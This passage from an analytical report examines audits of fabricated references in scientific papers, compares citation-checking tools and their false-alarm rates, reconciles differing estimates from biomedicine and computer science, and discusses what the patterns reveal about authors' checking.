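The January paper attributed 78.5 percent of the phantoms to parsing failures and only 5.1 percent, or 48 citations, to pure invention, which was already a strong hint that something was wrong. İlter still presented 17 percent as the share of citations that led nowhere, argued that the true figure was probably higher, and calculated that the proportion of good citations would halve in under four generations of papers.

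A question from a reader, Rafał Wrona, prompted the re-audit. This time İlter read the references from the LaTeX files in which the authors had written their papers, so no program had to reconstruct them from a PDF. İlter then traced what had happened to each of the 939 phantoms:

- 652 were real works that the new program verified automatically.
- 208 matched no reference in the source files. They were apparently pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the old program had taken for citations.
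- 42 were real works with a metadata error, non-academic sources, or references that the new program had been unable to check.
- 37 needed review by hand, and none of them was fabricated.

Many of the supposedly invented DOIs came from a single bug. When PDF extraction dropped the space after a DOI, the old program read the following text as part of the DOI, and the result did not resolve. This bug accounts for 116 of the 154 citations that İlter had classed as broken links. Another 33 had DOIs that were cut off partway.

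The old program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers held 3,079 references, a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications. The other four were in a paper the program read, but it missed them. So none of the 13 was among the 939 phantoms, or anywhere else in the 5,514 citations behind the original figure. The 50 papers spanned about four and a half months, but İlter had described them as covering 16 months and read the flat trend over that time as a stable "equilibrium of decay".

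The new figure is much more credible, though it has weaknesses. İlter alone judged the 326 references that needed review. For 280 of them, İlter relied on the record the program had found and on general knowledge of the literature, without searching for each reference individually. Four references remain unresolved, and the 13 counted as fabricated include some that İlter considers only likely to be. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but the formula treats every reference as independent. Three papers supplied nine of the 13 fabrications, so the real uncertainty is wider. None of these weaknesses could bring the rate back near 17 percent.

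### How accurate the checkers are

Several groups have released tools that run these steps automatically. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and judged 71 sound and 33 problematic, which included wrong DOIs and mismatched authors as well as works they could not verify. The accuracy figures below are based on their counts.

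| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 69% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 66% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 65% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 64% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 40% |

A tool that accepted every reference would have been 68 percent accurate on this test, and only Hallucinator did better, by a single reference. Accuracy is a poor summary here because RefChecker missed just one of the 33 problematic references, while accepting everything would miss them all. But RefChecker also flagged 36 sound references, which a user would have had to check by hand. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers.

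False alarms depend heavily on how clean the references are. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built one test set from clean library records, some of which they altered to make fakes, and another from references in real manuscripts. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the clean set, but 1,380 of the 2,889 (48 percent) in the manuscript set. Shi and colleagues' tool caught all 467 fakes in the manuscript set and wrongly flagged 100 genuine references (3.5 percent). That result is impressive, but the tool's developers also built the test.

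How many fakes a tool catches also depends on the kind of fake. Hallucinator caught 29 of the 33 problematic references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but only about a quarter of the fakes when Li and colleagues tried it. Most of their fakes were real references with one detail changed, such as the year or page range, whereas Hallucinator's result is based on the title and authors.

Li and colleagues argue that classifying every reference as either "real" or "fake" is part of the problem. Their tool has a third category for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. They still want a person to verify every flag before an editor acts on it, because a mistaken flag could damage an author's reputation.

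### Why most flags are false alarms

When fabricated references are rare, even a very good checker will mostly flag real ones. Suppose it examines 10,000 references at İlter's corrected rate of 0.14 percent, so that 14 are fabricated and 9,986 are real. If it catches all 14 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones, it raises about 100 false alarms. About 88 percent of its flags are then wrong, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all the references correctly.

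No checker in these comparisons has shown a false-alarm rate as low as 1 percent on references from real manuscripts. At 3.5 percent, a checker would raise about 25 false alarms for every fabrication. At the rate Badalova and Mayr measured for Hallucinator, it would raise roughly 320 for every fabrication it caught. This is not obvious from their test, because nearly a third of the references were problematic and Hallucinator raised only 28 false flags alongside 29 correct ones. To bring false alarms down to one per fabrication, a checker would have to wrongly flag no more than one real reference in 700.

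Counting the flags in each paper helps because fabricated references often come in groups, unlike most stray parsing errors. Among the papers in which Sakai and colleagues' software flagged a single reference, only 5.45 percent contained a fabricated one. With four flags, the share was 61 percent, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained at least one. However, reviewing only papers with several flags would miss about two in five of the papers with fabrications, since 123 of the 295 papers in which the researchers confirmed a fabrication had just one.

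### False entries in the databases

Every audit assumes that a work listed in its databases exists, but this assumption is becoming less safe. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, without a copy of the work, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. No such paper was presented at the meeting, but other papers had cited it. An author who looked it up on Google Scholar would have found what seemed to be confirmation that it existed.

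Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind have multiplied since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Such entries can also mislead their own method, which accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited a work with the same title. This rule correctly accepts many real but obscure publications, but it would also accept the much-cited Van der Geer paper, which does not exist.

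Two teams can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. Xu and colleagues came across a supposed 2018 article about detecting tampered computer chips from thermal maps. It appeared in Google Scholar only as a citation, a consistent group of researchers had cited it, and the volume and page numbers did not fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect it may be an internal or restricted document but counted it as nonexistent, whereas it would probably have passed under Zhao and colleagues' rule.

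For now, this loophole is probably small. Chatbots tend to invent a new title each time, so most fabricated references appear in a single paper, and a rule that requires several citing papers will still catch them. The risk comes from authors copying one another's reference lists, as they did long before chatbots. Each copy makes a false entry look better established, and a checker that stores its past results, as Xu and colleagues' does, will keep accepting a title it has accepted once. Searching the conference proceedings or the journal's own archive avoids the problem, but an automatic checker that relies on a general index will not search them.

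## What audits of published papers found

In May 2026, two research teams reported how often they had found fabricated references in recent biomedical papers. One counted 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, while the other estimated the equivalent of nearly 1,400. Results from audits of computer science conferences vary less, and most put the share of affected papers in 2025 between 1 and 5 percent. The increase over time is much more certain than the total, because every team that compared earlier and later years found one.

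### The count in biomedicine

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and published the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit covered 126 million references in about 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. About 97.1 million of those references had a DOI or a PubMed number that the team could look up.

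For each reference with an identifier, software fetched the identifier's record and compared it with the reference. Filters excluded clear mismatches that had harmless causes, such as abbreviated titles, and the software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary reference error if the title existed but belonged to a different identifier.

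An analysis of PubMed-indexed papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently a misprint.) In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

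The team also counted fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which differs from the number of affected papers because one paper can contain several. That rate rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The "12-fold" increase in news reports is the rise in this rate up to the end of 2025. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, when it reached one in 277. At that share, about 36 of every 10,000 papers contained the roughly 57 fabricated references.

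It is less clear how many of the 4,046 a person has confirmed. CIDRAP gives the system's precision as 91 percent, meaning that 91 percent of the references it flagged as fabricated were. Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at the medical evidence organization Cochrane, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated the approach on 500 records. Reviewers confirmed about 455 fabricated references if the system had flagged all 500, and fewer if the 500 included references it had not flagged. Flemyng complained of "lacking considerable details about the methods".

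At 91 percent precision, about 360 of the 4,046 works flagged as fake would be real, which makes little difference to a tenfold rise. Precision does not measure how many fakes the system missed, and that number could be far larger.

Topaz and colleagues are cautious about the cause, and mention paper mills and changes in which journals the archive indexes as well as chatbots. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, and they attribute this timing to the delay between submission and publication, which they put at 100 to 200 days. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is mid-2023, so the explanation works only if authors took about another year to start using chatbots for references.

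Affected papers were more common among review articles, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6 for other types. The higher rate is worrying because doctors and guideline writers rely on reviews, but reviews also tend to cite more works, so each has more chances to contain a fake reference. One publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to name the publisher, and told Retraction Watch that the problem was concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers.

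### An estimate from four collections

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that their software could not match to a real title. They took the rate before chatbots as a baseline for ordinary errors and attributed the excess to AI, without trying to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. If 1 percent of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.3 percent in 2025, for example, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3 percent. This method avoids the false alarms in a raw count of unmatched references, provided that ordinary errors are as common now as they were before chatbots.

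They applied the method to 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 in four collections. Three were preprint servers, where authors post papers before or without peer review, and the fourth was a random tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers. The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Main subjects | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
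| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, so the widely quoted 2025 figure depends mostly on the biomedical estimate, the one that conflicts with Topaz's count.

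The SSRN rate is the least certain of the four. If 767 references are 1.91 percent of the month's total, that total was only about 40,000. SSRN averaged nearly ten times that many references a month over the whole period. Zhao and colleagues took these references from Crossref, a registry to which publishers submit data, and perhaps few of the newest preprints had references there yet. The highest rate in the study seems to come from a small and possibly unusual group of papers.

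Like Topaz, they found the steepest growth from mid-2024. They suggest that AI tools could by then search the web and assemble citations automatically. This explanation is a little surprising, because tools with search tend to invent fewer references than models without it. But the number of fake references could have grown even as each tool improved if many more authors began using AI to compile their reference lists.

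Within PubMed Central, rates were much lower in journals in the top tenth by impact and much higher in those in the bottom tenth. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear trend, so a journal's standing is a poor guide to its reference lists unless it is in the top or bottom tenth.

### *Nature*'s sample

For their *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. The company randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including books and conference papers, in equal numbers from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s news team checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, and 22 cited only real works. The reporters could not reach a conclusion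 about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

If the rate of 65 in 4,000 holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain an invalid reference. With sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from about 86,000 to 142,000. A larger uncertainty is whether five big publishers, sampled equally, resemble the rest of the literature. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Naddaf and Quill that the true number is almost certainly higher, because smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking. The reporters also did not check a few hundred publications that the software had rated as carrying some risk, so 65 is a minimum even for the sample.

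The 110,000 and Zhao and colleagues' 146,932 are similar in size but don't confirm each other, because the first is the number of publications across all of scholarship and the second is the number of references in four collections.

### Computer science conferences

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from 2021, before chatbots, and 2025, after them. Their program flagged every reference without an exact title match, and they checked the flagged ones by hand, opening the cited volume if a web search failed. They found no false references in the 2021 proceedings and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7 percent). The share of affected papers in 2025 ranged from under 2 to nearly 6 percent by conference.

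Some of the 38 are real papers with the right authors but a reworded title, so they are metadata errors, not fabrications. Such errors were also absent in 2021. People often misspell titles but seldom paraphrase them, so the rewording suggests that a language model handled the reference. One of the fabricated titles did appear on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers, but it belonged to an unfinished manuscript with empty figures, uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

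In computational linguistics, Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. The number citing a nonexistent work rose from 20 (0.28 percent) in 2024 to 275 (2.59 percent) in 2025. During 2025, the rate rose from 1.8 percent at the first conference to 3.7 percent at the last. The rate in the last conference's main program, where standards are highest, was nearly as high, at 3.3 percent.

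These counts are minimums, because Sakai and colleagues began with references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues. They also stopped checking a paper once they had found one fabrication, so they have no total for fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for the field's 2026 annual meeting found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent works.

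Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and found a smaller rise from a higher starting point. Between 2020 and 2024, 0.76 to 0.98 percent of each year's papers contained an invalid reference, and in 2025 the share was 1.61 percent. Chatbots cannot have caused a rate near 1 percent well before ChatGPT's release. They also counted copied errors, such as the wrong AugMix title. At the earlier average of 0.89 percent, about 105 fewer of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have contained an invalid reference. The overall rate was almost the same in AI venues (1.08 percent) and security venues (1.01 percent).

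Two audits of papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 disagree sharply. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 100 fabricated references from 53 of the 4,841 papers they scanned, or 1.1 percent. GPTZero's staff had checked each reference, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which reanalyzes the list. The company has a commercial interest in finding fakes. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive said that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, had hired it to screen submissions. But the list is public, and most entries are hard to defend. Two name the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". A few are milder, such as a real paper cited with two authors missing, one added, and the wrong conference. The company says it found hundreds of cases and listed only those nobody had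 reported, so 1.1 percent is a minimum.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put the NeurIPS figure much higher. They estimate that roughly one paper in twenty at each of NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference contains at least two likely fabrications. They counted only nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists, not ordinary errors in the year or venue.

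Even so, a small rate of false alarms could produce a result like this. If software wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of real references, and each paper had 50, about one paper in twenty would get two or more false flags by chance. RefChecker, the tool Russinovich and colleagues used, wrongly flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although that test also counted lesser errors. False alarms would not explain why Russinovich and colleagues saw increases at several venues after ChatGPT's release, so part of their figure is probably real. Checking a few hundred of their flags by hand would show how much.

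The available figures for ICLR 2026 cover submissions, many of which the conference later rejected. GPTZero first reported problems in 60 of 300 sampled submissions, or 20 percent, according to Bienz and colleagues. The company later screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. The conference's program chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. That is 5 percent of the roughly 20,000 submissions, even with false alarms included, so the earlier sample cannot have been typical. The chairs declined to say how many manuscripts they rejected.

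Denny and colleagues searched computing education papers published since 2021 and found 30 fabricated references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 percent of papers contained them. These numbers are small enough that a single careless author can change them substantially, and one paper at another conference contained seven of the 30.

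The audit also left most references unexamined. About 74,000 of the 113,588 matched nothing in the ACM's records, many presumably because they cite work published elsewhere, and Denny and colleagues followed up only the 904 of these that seemed to cite a computing education venue.

The following table shows the audits that give the share of affected papers at two dates.

| Papers | What counted as a false reference | Earlier share | Later share |
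|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing, four conferences | Title not at the cited location | 0% (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Computational linguistics, three conferences | No such work, or two or more key details wrong | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| AI and security, eight venues | Untraceable work, or seriously wrong title | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Biomedicine, PubMed Central | Mismatched identifier, and title in no database | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |

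The differences between rows are weak evidence of which field is more careless, because the teams used different definitions and could check different shares of the references.

### Social science, law and the humanities

Zhao and colleagues used one method across many fields, so their figures are better for comparing fields. They found markedly higher rates of fabricated references in social science and computer science than elsewhere, and noted that researchers in both fields use AI heavily for writing. Across arXiv's subfields, those with higher estimated AI use tended to have higher rates of fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44.

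The social science estimate comes from SSRN and has the weakness already described. SSRN also covers economics, law and the humanities, so the 1.91 percent is a combined rate for all these fields. The method searches for titles, so it works poorly in disciplines where references omit them.

One journal editor's experience suggests that fake references are a serious problem in social science, at least among submissions. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. One month at one journal is weak evidence, and the journal published none of those papers. But Johnston confirmed the suspicious references by hand, and a quarter is far above any rate found in published papers.

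### Why the two biomedical estimates differ

The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues examined have 51 references each on average. At their estimated rate of 0.27 percent, that is about 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's highest figure is 56.9 per 10,000 papers, about 1/24 of that. The gap would be wider if both figures were for the same date, because Topaz's is for early 2026 and Zhao's is for August 2025, when Topaz's rate would have been lower.

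Much of the gap probably comes from Topaz's reliance on identifiers. Topaz counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to another paper's record. Many invented references have no identifier or one that does not resolve. The DOI of the nonexistent article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, for example, does not resolve, so there would have been no record to compare the reference with.

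A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article made the same objection, and suggested that many of the fakes Topaz did catch had acquired their identifiers from publishers' software, which looks for the closest match. The reader gave a 2025 article in *Applied Materials Today* as an example of what the method misses. It has nine apparently invented references whose DOIs did not work, including one by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". That journal is outside PubMed Central, but the method would also have missed fakes of the same kind inside it.

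Topaz's team left about 28.5 million references unchecked, or 23 percent of the total. If these account for the whole gap, roughly 1,340 of the 114,000 or so unchecked references per 10,000 papers would have to be fabricated, a rate of 1.2 percent. That is about ninety times the rate among the references Topaz did check, which was about 0.013 percent at the end of 2025. Such a large difference is more plausible than it sounds, because fabricated references should be concentrated among those without identifiers. Software that looks for a matching identifier will usually find none for a fabricated reference.

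Zhao's figure could also be too high, because the excess may include real works that the databases had not yet indexed. Databases have had years to index works that were new in 2021, but much less time for those new in 2025. If one reference in 20 were to very recent work, and one in 20 of those were missing from every index, the unmatched rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points, which is almost the entire excess in PubMed Central. These proportions are only illustrative, and Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar last, which should have caught many recent papers.

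Unmatched references are more common in papers whose abstracts show signs of AI writing. Slow indexing could explain some of this pattern, because researchers in fast-moving fields may both cite newer work and use AI more, but it probably does not explain all of it.

Hand-checked audits in computer science also give lower rates than Zhao's method. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that about 0.05 percent of the references in the 2025 papers they checked were invalid. İlter's corrected audit of AI surveys, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), found 0.14 percent. Zhao's estimate for arXiv is 0.39 percent. The studies covered different papers, and Xu's had all passed peer review at selective venues, but lower rates are what one would expect if some of the references in Zhao's excess were real works.

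*Nature*'s sample falls between the two biomedical estimates. It had 65 affected publications in 4,000, or about 160 per 10,000. If these averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, as in Topaz's data, the rate would be about 230 references per 10,000 publications, over four times Topaz's rate at the end of 2025 and about a sixth of Zhao's. This is only a rough guide to biomedicine because the sample covered every subject.

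*Nature*'s and Zhao's estimates are closer when measured as a share of papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The smallest increase, 2 points, is slightly more than *Nature*'s 1.6 percent and about nine times Topaz's 0.22 percent for 2025.

Topaz's count is therefore good evidence that fabricated references have increased, but it is almost certainly far below the true total. The true rate in biomedical papers from late 2025 is probably between 200 and 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000.

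Hand-checking a random sample of 2,000 references without identifiers from PubMed Central papers of late 2025 could considerably reduce the uncertainty about why Topaz's and Zhao's results differ. If such references account for the whole gap, about 23 of the 2,000 will be fabricated. If they are fabricated no more often than the ones Topaz checked, there will probably be none. Zhao and colleagues could also rerun their search on the same papers in a year or two. Most of the real works should be indexed by then, so the unmatched rate would fall if slow indexing had inflated it.

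### Citations that do not support the claim

None of these audits compared papers' claims with the cited sources, so none measured how common unsupported citations are. Zhao and colleagues write that such citations are more common than invented titles and harder to detect, and that reliable methods for finding them are still being developed. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations from AI are the "bigger and more important problem". *Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) warns that such citations could distort risk estimates and treatment recommendations in gastroenterology and hepatology.

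The older evidence suggests that Hosseini is right about the size of the problem. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0 percent of quotations in medical papers seriously misrepresented their source before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues put the rate of fabricated references in PubMed Central at 0.27 percent, about a thirtieth of that, and theirs is the higher of the two biomedical estimates. If AI had raised the share of serious quotation errors from 8.0 to 8.3 percent, it would have added about as many bad citations as all of those fabricated references, and auditors who checked only whether references exist would have missed the increase.

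Researchers could look for such a change by comparing quotations with their sources. They would need about 2,500 quotations from papers published before 2023 and another 2,500 from recent papers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the overall quotation error rate from 16.9 to 20 percent. The same people would have to judge both sets, because results vary so much between teams.

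## What the pattern of false references says about authors' checking

A fabricated reference in print shows that nobody caught it, but not how many others the author caught or how many references the author took from AI. A low rate of fabricated references in print could therefore mean that authors check carefully or that they seldom ask a chatbot for references.

### One published rate, many levels of checking

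Call the share of published references that are fabricated P. It depends on the share of references that authors take from AI (s), the share of those that are fabricated (h), and the share of the fabrications that someone catches before publication (c):

P = s × h × (1 − c)

Zhao and colleagues put P at 0.39 percent for arXiv in August 2025. If h is 20 percent, as Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the first three rows of this table all give about that value of P. The last row also does, but it assumes a much better tool.

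| References taken from AI (s) | Share of those fabricated (h) | Fabrications caught (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 96% |
| 39% | 1% | 0% |

Nobody checks anything in the first and last rows, while people in the third catch 24 of every 25 fabrications. The audits measure only P, so they cannot measure complacency.

Even if we knew c, it would be an average across authors. Suppose every author takes 20 percent of their references from AI. The published rate of false references would be the same if every author caught 90 percent of the fabrications as if nine in ten authors caught all of them and the tenth checked nothing.

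Moderators, reviewers and editors also contribute to c. Their contribution is small on arXiv, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references get past the moderators. Allowing for this lowers the authors' own catch rate only to about 88 percent in the second row and 95 percent in the third.

Journals may catch far more false references than they publish. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags roughly ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in publications. Yet when Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. These findings are compatible because Zhao's sample contains only preprints that journals accepted. Journals may reject many bad papers that contain false references but rarely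 correct the references in the papers they publish.

The formula also leaves out copying. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. That author also failed to check the reference, but may never have used a chatbot.

### Thin spread and clusters

We might learn more from how fabricated references are distributed among papers than from their overall rate. If authors write their own papers, take some references from a chatbot and fail to look up a few, we should see one or two fakes among many real references, in papers by unconnected people.

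If a model writes a whole paper, or its whole reference list, and nobody reads the result, that paper should contain many false references. Generating a whole paper has become easy. Data & Society's *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance* describes how the son of Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, asked a chatbot how to publicize a new theory of the universe. The chatbot produced a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

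Paper mills should leave a trail across papers, such as the same authors or journal turning up repeatedly with fabrications on unrelated topics.

Zhao and colleagues found that false references were mostly spread thinly across papers. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of papers at each level of contamination over the period they studied.

| Collection | Papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
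|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| bioRxiv | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| SSRN | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 1.4 | 0.02 |

They conclude that a few offenders cannot explain the increase. That is right if we count papers, but less clear if we count references, because one paper full of fakes contributes as many as dozens of papers with one or two each. On SSRN, the extra 2 percent of papers with at least half their references unmatched would account for at least 1 percentage point of the 1.91 percent fabrication rate, or more than half of all the fakes, if those papers cite as many works as the rest. The same calculation gives about 40 percent of the fakes on bioRxiv, 13 percent on arXiv and 3 percent in PubMed Central. These shares are probably too high, since a paper with only two references needs just one unmatched reference to reach 50 percent. Still, wholesale generation could explain much of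 the problem on SSRN and very little of it in biomedical journals.

Xu and colleagues also found that most of the 604 affected papers had few invalid references. About 89 percent had only one, while the other 68 papers had two or more, and the worst had nine. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the affected papers date from 2020 to 2025 and only about 105 of them belong to the rise in 2025. Most of the rest presumably contain the kinds of error that people made before chatbots. Xu and colleagues think the 68 papers with more than one invalid reference are more likely to be products of AI, though they cannot prove it for any one paper.

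In biomedicine, Topaz's team found one or two fabrications in 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91 percent) and three or more in the other 246, according to CIDRAP. Those 246 papers must contain between 18 and 37 percent of all fabrications. Topaz told Retraction Watch that in many of the papers with one or two, the fabrications were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified what an AI tool gave them.

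However, an audit that misses most fabrications will find only a few in papers that contain many. Suppose every affected paper contained ten fabrications and the audit had a one in ten chance of finding each. Among the papers it detected, 89 percent would show only one or two, almost exactly what Topaz's team reported. Real papers surely vary more than this, but the team did miss most fabrications if the higher estimates for biomedicine are anywhere near right.

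Smaller audits with closer reading found that fabrications clustered in a few papers. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two of the 50 surveys, seven in one and four in the other. If every reference had been equally likely to be fabricated, the survey with seven would have contained about 0.5 fabrications on average. In computing education, Denny and colleagues found 20 of the 30 fabrications in five of the 14 affected papers.

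İlter's result conflicts with Zhao's less than it seems to. The two surveys are very long, with 336 and 194 references, so only about 2 percent of the references in each are fabricated. Both would fall in the "up to 10%" column of Zhao's table.

Clusters like these suggest that the fake references were added together, perhaps from one request to a chatbot or in one co-author's section. In the longer survey, the same two invented co-authors appear on two different references. The other paper credits real systems to generic pairs such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa", and has more metadata errors than any other paper in the audit. İlter thinks independent human mistakes are unlikely to explain these patterns, but cautions that the references alone cannot establish how they got there.

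### How much checking a false reference rules out

The papers with the most fabricated references are the best evidence that nobody checked. Topaz's team describes a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references they could check were fabricated. Each fake fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. An author who looked up any three of the 30 at random would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Retraction Watch mentions an article on bowel surgery in which a librarian found that 12 of 14 references did not exist. Looking up two of the 14 at random would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

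A single fake reference rules out much less. An author who looks up 30 of a paper's 40 references will still miss one fake a quarter of the time. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in Chinese, that a near miss of this kind had prompted the audit. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that these tools invent references, had checked all the citations. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor queried a citation that turned out to be a fake added by the tool. It would be unfair to call Topaz complacent, though a last check of the final version might have caught the fake.

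A paper with only one fake reference may also have gone unchecked. If a tool invents 2 percent of its references and an author pastes in 40 of them unread, the paper has a 45 percent chance of containing no fakes, a 36 percent chance of exactly one, and a 19 percent chance of more. About two-thirds of the papers with any fakes would then contain just one. As tools improve, it will become harder to tell a reference list that nobody read from one that a careful author nearly finished checking.

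Paper mill output can look as ordinary. Topaz's team found two authors who shared 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. The 11 papers contained 15 fabricated references, or 1.4 each, the same as the average for all affected papers in the audit. The repeated names and scattered subjects suggested a paper mill, but two prolific people using a chatbot could produce the same pattern. Naddaf and Quill report that nobody knows how much paper mills contribute.

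Screening by publishers also keeps some papers with false references out of print. A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher usually rejects a submission if problem references make up more than a small proportion of the list, and otherwise returns it to the author. Editors are also more likely to notice ten fake references than one.

The simplest explanation for most affected papers, at least outside SSRN, is still that their authors failed to check a few references. But most of the audits cannot show whether an author skipped one lookup or all of them.

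### Who is affected

Affected papers tend to come from newcomers. Zhao and colleagues paired each affected paper with an unaffected one from the same month and field, then counted what the last-named author had published before 2023. Last-named authors on affected papers had published 62 percent less on arXiv, 63 percent less on bioRxiv, 73 percent less on SSRN and 27 percent less in PubMed Central.

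Newcomers might check less, use AI more, or know too little about the field to notice a fake. Zhao and colleagues did not match the papers on AI use, so their comparison cannot separate these possibilities. By 2025, researchers with affected papers were publishing almost as much as the comparison group. Relative to that group, their output had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN, which suggests heavy use of AI. But some catching up would have happened anyway, since many people with few papers before 2023 were just starting their careers.

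Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, found more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors post preprints frequently. This seems to contradict the idea that newcomers use AI more, but both can be true if the heaviest users wrote little before 2023 and write a lot now.

Knowing less about a field should matter only to authors who judge a reference by whether it looks familiar, since a student can click a DOI as easily as a professor can. If newcomers let more fake references through because they know less, then many authors must be relying on recognition instead of checking that references exist.

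The names in fabricated references offer a hint that people screen references by eye. Where Zhao and colleagues could match these names to real people, those people had 69 percent more publications than those listed in comparable real references. Models may generate famous names more often, or they may generate obscure and famous names alike, with the obscure ones more often prompting someone to check. Comparing published fakes with fakes straight from a chatbot would help to settle this, because screening by eye should make famous names more common in the published ones.

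Solo authors and small teams have higher rates of false references than large teams. More co-authors means more chances to notice a fake. If each author had a one in five chance of spotting it, a solo author would miss 80 percent of fakes and a team of five would miss 33 percent. But this assumes every co-author checks the references, and many may leave them to whoever is writing. Solo authors may also use AI more because they have no colleagues to share the work, and outsiders who generate a whole paper with a chatbot probably tend to work alone.

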